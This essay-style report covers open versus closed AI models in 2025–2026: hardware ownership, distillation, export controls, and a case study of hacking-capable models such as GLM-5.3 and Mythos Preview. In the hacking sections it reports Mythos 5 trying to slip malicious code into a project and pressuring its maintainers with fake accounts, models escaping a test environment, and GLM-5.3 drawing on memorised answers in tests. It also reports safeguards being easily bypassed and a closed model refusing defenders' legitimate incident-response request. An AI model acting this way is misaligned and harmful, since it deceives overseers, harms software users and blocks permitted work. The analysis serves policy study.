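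In a survey for Mozilla's report, 1,411 developers named the obstacles they face with open models. The most common was high computing costs (27%), followed by security, privacy or legal concerns (26%) and continuing maintenance (24%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. More developers used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), but open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach a finished product. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, which makes its evidence of these difficulties more credible. Developers have more technical skill than most people, so a village school or a small charity would probably find deployment harder.

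Small models can be enough when the job is narrow. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In East Africa, farmers photograph a diseased cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. Neither group had to wait for a large company to see a market for these tools. The tools make their owners more independent, but wouldn't help much in a contest with someone who has a data centre.

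A downloaded model also comes without most of the knowledge needed to build a successor. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### Who owns the hardware and who uses AI

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Heim and two colleagues, 2025) catalogued about 500 of the large computing clusters that companies and governments use for AI. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the catalogue and China about 15%. Companies owned 80% of it, up from 40% in 2019. The largest cluster, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips, and its hardware alone cost about $7 billion. The catalogue covered only 10–20% of the world's total, so the shares are rough, but no plausible correction would show that ownership was widely spread.

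Most countries have no such hardware. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that researchers at the University of Oxford had found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the centres that other organisations could use. A university in Kenya can download Kimi K3.1 Pro as easily as one in California, but it will probably have to run the model on a foreign company's machines.

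AI use is spreading faster than ownership of AI hardware, but unevenly. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries (the "global North") used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the rest of the world. The gap had widened slightly since the first half of the year. In the United Arab Emirates, the share was 64%.

These estimates count someone who asks one question a month as a user, so they are a poor measure of how much people use AI. Anthropic's figures for its own customers in 2025 show a larger divide. Singapore's use of Claude was 4.6 times what its working-age population would predict, while Nigeria's was 0.2 times, a 23-fold difference per working-age person. One company's customers aren't representative of all AI users, but Comin and Mestieri found the same pattern for telephones and cars, which poorer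 countries adopted but used much less than richer ones.

Open models are widely used. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to the model they choose, had open weights. Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they probably care more about price than most AI users do. Mozilla estimated in July that open models accounted for about a third of all AI use.

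In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say they think newer open models, such as Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and other tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for. They dismiss the excitement over DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 because they think nobody used that model for anything of economic value.

Yet open models earn only 4% of the revenue, by the same Mozilla estimate. According to Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, three companies took 88% of what businesses spent on direct access to language models in 2025: Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Low prices save users money, but the revenue that pays for the next generation of models goes almost entirely to companies that keep their models closed, so developers of open models have to find funding elsewhere.

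### How capability spreads

Open releases spread capability fastest, but they depend on a few companies' choices. Users who have a model's weights can run it without its developer, but they still rely on the developer to release the next version. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier when it came out in 2024, by Raschka's count. In April 2026 Meta offered its new model, Muse Spark, only through its own service, according to Epoch AI's data. Amazon has since moved toward open releases. If Moonshot and other Chinese developers had also kept their models closed, open models would have been 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December instead of 93. At METR's doubling time, that would have raised the leader's advantage from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 3.1.

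Followers also need less computing power to reach a level that others have already reached. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.5 at 148 and GPT-5 at 150, and estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computing to train, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative because OpenAI hasn't published one. Needing less computing lets more developers train models at a given level, but it also helps the leaders go further, which is the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe.

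Using a model has become cheaper too. Mozilla reports that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, halving roughly every seven and a half months. Prices may not keep falling. In August 2026 DeepSeek multiplied the price of its models' output by between 2.3 and 4.6. Open weights give customers some protection against such increases, because another company with enough chips can host the same model and charge less.

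Distillation spreads capability without the leading developer's consent. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers, without needing the stronger model's weights. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to pass as an ordinary customer's.

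In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had already defended the practice in talks in July, calling it a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). It is standard, since developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones. Distillation isn't in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors.

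Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes. An unnamed American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. If the official is right, open models stay close to the frontier partly because the leading developers sell access to their best systems. A developer that stopped selling access could then widen its lead, as well as depriving its customers of those systems.

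The most bottom-up route would be for volunteers to train a large model together over the internet. In a data centre, thousands of chips share their results after every small step of training, but home and office connections are far too slow for that. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In their tests with eight sites, it worked as well as the usual method and needed 500 times less communication.

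Prime Intellect, a start-up, used a version of this method in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion parameters on computers on three continents. By March 2026 another group had trained Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that models read). Its training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, based on a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from April 2026, is 20 times the Covenant-72B figure, and its speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about 140 times that figure.

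So people can train a useful model this way, but not one near the frontier. Each participant needs something closer to a small data centre than a laptop, because in the basic method each site holds a full copy of the model, and 72 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 144 gigabytes before training begins. Someone still has to choose the data, check for faulty or malicious contributions and decide what to do with the result.

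### Who can withhold access

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it could cut off a closed model. Around 12 June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, about three days after Fable 5 became public, going by Raschka's dates. Anthropic had to shut down both models almost overnight, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

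The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Brittany Miller, 2026), and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Customers got the model back within three weeks, but the terms gave the government more knowledge of how people misuse it. That knowledge could help stop an attack, but the reporting would worry Gladstein's dissident if her own government received the reports and defined malicious activity broadly.

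Nobody could have switched off a downloaded model in this way. By 4 November people could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which outscores Fable 5 on the general index, so a permanent ban on Fable 5 might have delayed public access to that level of ability by only about five months. The delay might have been longer if Kimi's developers learnt from Fable's answers. The general index also doesn't measure the specific abilities that worry security officials. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, writes that Washington debated a ban on open weights over the summer and decided against one.

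Companies can also give different people different versions of one model. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share an underlying model. Fable is open to any paying customer but has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. In its announcement of the current versions, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos.

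This is close to the arrangement Howard warned about in 2023, with a restricted service for the public and the full model for insiders. The public version is less narrow than he expected, since Fable 5.2 has the highest general score of any public model. Giving trusted defenders access first could also allow them time to make repairs. But Anthropic decides who counts as trusted, and a volunteer who maintains widely used software may find it harder to qualify than a bank.

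Developers' own staff get access first. All the lags above compare open models with publicly available ones, and both Epoch AI and Raschka warn that laboratories may have had better models in private. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. If a company now keeps its best model to itself for three months, a public lag of 4.4 months becomes a real lag of 7.4 months. At METR's doubling time, this raises the company's advantage over users of open models from a factor of 2.3 to 4.2.

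Outsiders can't easily check how long the real delay is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research inside the company, which would show whether its lead is likely to grow. Anthropic gave METR unusually good access and let it publish its main conclusions about risk. But the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Publishing that evidence might have narrowed the gap between Anthropic and its rivals, but it might also have helped more of them build the systems whose risks METR was assessing.

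## Hacking ability in 2026: from restricted access to free download

In 2026 an advanced AI hacking ability went from a restricted model to a free download in less than five months. One company first shared its model only with chosen defenders, and a rival then released a similar one to everyone. People on both sides of the argument about spreading AI capability had predicted the consequences, so the case is a useful test of their views.

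### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can take advantage of, and an exploit is code that does so. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits without human help. The company kept the model off the market and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

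Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which dated from February, about four months earlier. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put its running costs at roughly half those of closed models with similar abilities.

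On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Before the release, only selected security partners could use the model. The weights were still unavailable on 18 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published them after the review, on about 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

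### How close GLM-5.3 came

In a test of exploit building, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 56 times (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12% and 14%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time, so the test doesn't show that either model was better. Both models usually failed, but an attacker can retry after a failure.

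The models differed much more in their safeguards. Fasano and colleagues found that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious people could do, but acknowledged that it could also help defenders. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it benefits if customers think a free alternative is dangerous.

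Assessors with less to gain also found GLM-5.3 very capable. On 17 September CAISI described it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double the previous model's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several stages that depended on one another. The model completed three of them at least once and refused none, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In another of Irregular's tests, the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in public code. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that it drew on code it remembered from training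 in about 80% of the successful runs they examined. Its scores may therefore overstate how well it would do with unfamiliar software. Closed models also do this, so comparisons with them are less affected than the scores themselves.

Z.ai's own figures also need some care, because a long list of suspected flaws can shrink a great deal when people check it. The company said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, and that some were about 40 years old. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark called CyberGym but did worse than Western models on other security tests. noze points out that when the researchers who built CyberGym ran their own search for new flaws, they got 759 crashes but confirmed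 only nine previously unknown vulnerabilities by hand.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking gap between open and closed models for longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Other comparisons give similar figures.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
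|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Blanco | GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview | Just under 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with leading closed models | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open models with the frontier in hacking | 6–7 months |
| Pogorelec | GLM-5.3 with GPT-5.2, the first closed model to show similar results in Irregular's tests | About 8 months |

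*The lags for Blanco and Pogorelec are calculated from release or announcement dates.*

Like the lags in general ability, these leave out the time when only a developer's own staff had the closed model.

### Little harm, then Black October

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued on 6 October that GLM-5.3 had changed little in more than a month as a free download. He also claimed that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more break-ins but no sudden jump in danger. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of the model.

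Lambert was right about the public evidence at the time, but 39 days is a short time to judge by. Criminals need time to set up a new model, choose targets and collect their money, and victims may take months to notice a break-in.

Later that month, companies and researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began to call the month "Black October". The number of disclosures is a poor measure of harm, because a disclosure doesn't mean that anyone has used the flaw. It may even be good news, since the software's owners can then fix the problem.

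The most serious disclosure concerned PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers using GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, found two critical flaws that could let attackers take over the computer running a site. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that one flaw was 14 years old, and that someone had noticed it in 2024 but nobody thought it mattered. The PHP Foundation planned to release a fix on 21 October, but the news got out more than six hours early. The discussion site 4chan stopped accepting posts, and several smaller sites shut down until they could install the fix.

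According to Mowshowitz, Amazon reported that attackers had been exploiting the flaw since 17 October, four days before the announcement. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said on 21 October that it had seen no attacks. On 26 October it confirmed them and gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix their systems, as Lake (2026) reports in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*. It isn't clear which AI model, if any, the attackers used.

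The evidence of AI use is better for an earlier campaign. On 25 September a hacker sent AI agents to break into more than 1,200 websites and let them work unsupervised. They got into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026). The hacker spent about $5,000 on DeepSeek and Claude Code, or roughly $50 per successful break-in. Almost anyone who wants to attack a poorly protected company can afford that.

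This campaign is weaker evidence against open weights than it appears. Claude Code runs on closed models, and the hacker paid by the token, which suggests that companies were running both tools and could have cut off the account. An open model may have made the campaign cheaper, but the hacker evidently didn't need to run a private copy of it.

Two other incidents in October have no clear link to an open-weight model. An AI agent attacked the coding platform OpenCode for two days. Intruders got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users, and some people lost as much as $1,700, according to Forlini. Late in the month the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft, but Lambert notes that cryptocurrency companies suffered many large thefts before AI could hack.

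Restricting access to a model doesn't protect people from the model itself, and some incidents had no human attacker. During a test by AISI in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to pressure the people who maintained it. They refused, and Lake reports that AISI said the attempt caused no harm outside the test.

So none of these attacks clearly came from a model run privately from downloaded weights, but such attacks are the hardest to trace. Anthropic can search its records for customers who misuse Claude and publish what it finds, but nobody holds such records for a model on a criminal's own machine. The public record will therefore overrepresent attacks that used closed models. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the privacy of running an open model makes such models more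 important to criminals than a stronger model they can't get.

On 30 October, Lambert largely stood by the earlier argument but admitted being "nervous about it". Lambert, who isn't a security expert, was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive period in which the whole industry would have to change how it works with software. Lambert thought the word still fit for people who had already expected trouble. Lambert also stressed that finding a vulnerability is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find a flaw in the Firefox browser that could expose a visitor's files to a malicious website, but a criminal would still have had to set up such a website and get people to visit it.

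The dispute was still unsettled at the end of October. No disaster of the kind Wiblin feared had happened, but the calm Lambert described on 6 October had ended about two weeks later. Few people had said beforehand how much harm would count as a disaster, so both sides can easily feel vindicated.

Much of the early burden on defenders was extra work. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said demand for its emergency response team had risen by double digits in six weeks. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) reported that investigations one consultant could once have handled now needed between five and twenty people. When more people can generate plausible attacks, defenders also have to check the ones that don't work. Staff at another company, Armadin, spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which failed.

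### When defenders needed an open model

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, discovered that an AI agent was attacking it. Its staff asked a closed model for help, but its safeguards blocked the request. They switched to GLM-5.2, which helped them fend off the attack, according to Forlini. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) links the intrusion to OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment, rather than to a criminal using a free model.

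The refusal was an understandable mistake. To investigate a break-in, defenders have to work out what malicious code does, and a request for help with that can look much like an attacker's request. Unless a company knows who is asking, it can only make its model refuse both or answer both. Programmes such as Project Glasswing solve this by checking users in advance, but defenders who haven't already joined can't wait for approval during a break-in.

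Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, and one case can't show how often defenders run into this problem. It does show that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders, and that a model some way behind the frontier can be good enough for urgent defensive work. But the lack of refusals that made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face would make it equally useful to an attacker.

The Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, used both kinds of model during the PHP emergency. Attacks began soon after the announcement, and the archive went offline. According to Mowshowitz, its staff used Claude to write repairs for their older versions of PHP, tested the repairs with simulated attacks by models running on their own machines, and had the site back online within a day. The archive had staff who knew how to do this, but the owner of a small shop's website usually doesn't.

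### What the head start was worth

The defenders in Project Glasswing had 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. They could find thousands of flaws in that time, but a flaw stays dangerous until someone writes a fix and every user installs it.

Suppose defenders find every flaw on the first day and the owners of affected systems fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each month. If they fix half each month, about 4% are still open after a head start of 4.7 months. If they fix a fifth, 35% are still open. The same head start can therefore be very valuable to a company that updates its software automatically but give fairly weak protection to a hospital that has to test every change. Z.ai's two-week delay was much too short, since 73% of the flaws would still be open at the end of it even at the faster rate.

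Real defenders don't find every flaw on the first day. The PHP flaws were still there in October, more than six months after Project Glasswing began, although PHP is among the most widely used software on the web. This shows that even a large search can miss something very important. It doesn't make the programme a failure, because nobody knows how many of the 10,000 other vulnerabilities attackers would have exploited by then.

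The PHP case also suggests that flaws stay secret for less time when many people have capable models. Dan Lorenc, who was helping to prepare the fix, heard only that something serious was coming. Lorenc's team found the flaw that night with a frontier model, and attackers were exploiting it at about the same time. If one group can find a flaw by asking a model to look, others probably can too, so keeping it quiet for a month while preparing a fix is riskier than before.

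Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI has made old flaws easier to find and exploit but has not sped up defence. Yang thinks this could be temporary, since AI might eventually install repairs automatically without interrupting a website. Some defenders expect the present struggle to last 12 to 18 months, according to Sabin. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has a similar dangerous period, after both sides become good at finding flaws and before defenders have fixed nearly all of them.

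Less advanced measures can help in the meantime. The experts in Johnson (2026), *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, argue that companies can largely control the threat with familiar security practices. This is plausible for attacks like the $5,000 campaign, in which the agents failed against over 90% of their targets. Ordinary precautions seem less likely to have protected a website from an unannounced flaw in PHP.

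Advocates and critics of diffusion can both find support here. The restricted release gave defenders time they would not have had if Anthropic had published the weights in April. But the delay was useful only because defenders outside Anthropic could use the model, which supports spreading capability quickly to the people who maintain important software.

### The fight over a ban

Hacking was one reason for a dispute in Washington over open weights that began before GLM-5.3 existed. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, US officials considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded on 24 July with the letter supporting open weights that Microsoft published. *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights* (Davison, 2026) lists Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and IBM among the signatories.

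Many of them stood to lose money from a ban. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers that run them. Small companies build products on models they could not afford to train. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 such companies, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

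OpenAI signed too, although it mainly sells access to closed models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three weeks later its president, Greg Brockman, responded to the announcement of GLM-5.3 by warning about open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier. A company can oppose a general ban and still worry about particular models, but the two statements also suited OpenAI commercially, because it could support an open market while casting doubt on a competitor.

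Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) denied that the company had ever asked for one and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was still AI-enabled totalitarianism. An authoritarian government wouldn't need to publish its models' weights, so banning open models would do nothing to stop it.

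Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* (Revell, 2026) reports that he disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He also wanted the government to crack down on chip smuggling and distillation. All these measures would disadvantage Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but they could still be justified.

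In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, the programmer Xe Iaso (2026) argues that these proposals amount to a ban under another name. Iaso drafted the criticism in July, before GLM-5.3 came out. Whether it is fair depends on what the tests require. The developer of a closed model can pass by adding safeguards and watching for misuse, but the developer of an open model has to assume that some users will remove the safeguards, so an examiner would have to judge what the model can do without them. If the examiner failed every model that could build exploits, developers could still publish weaker models but could not legally publish anything like GLM-5.3.

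Z.ai has commercial reasons to publish its models, since a free model can attract investors and customers even if most people who download it never pay. Its shares rose more than 2,000% between its January stock market listing and late June, as GLM-5.2 attracted attention, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. It launched a service that scans software for vulnerabilities alongside GLM-5.3.

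Washington decided against a ban, according to Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian. The version under discussion would have done little about hacking, because it applied to American companies' use of Chinese models. It would have kept Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 against an intruder without stopping the hacker behind the September campaign, who was already breaking the law and spoke Chinese, according to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026).

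A wider ban could also prevent American developers from releasing dangerous models. That might slow the spread of future models, but only if China and other countries imposed similar bans. Existing copies would remain available. A column in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls keeping such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It urges governments to prepare, mainly by improving the security of their own and private companies' systems, for a world where anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

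In *Where the Weight Lies* (2026), also in Lawfare, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers ask whether a ban could be implemented and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control the technology it relies on. American export controls had made Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in June, which showed foreign governments and companies how quickly they could lose a closed model. A ministry or hospital outside the United States would have good reason to keep a downloaded model that Washington could not switch off, even if American companies were forbidden to use it.
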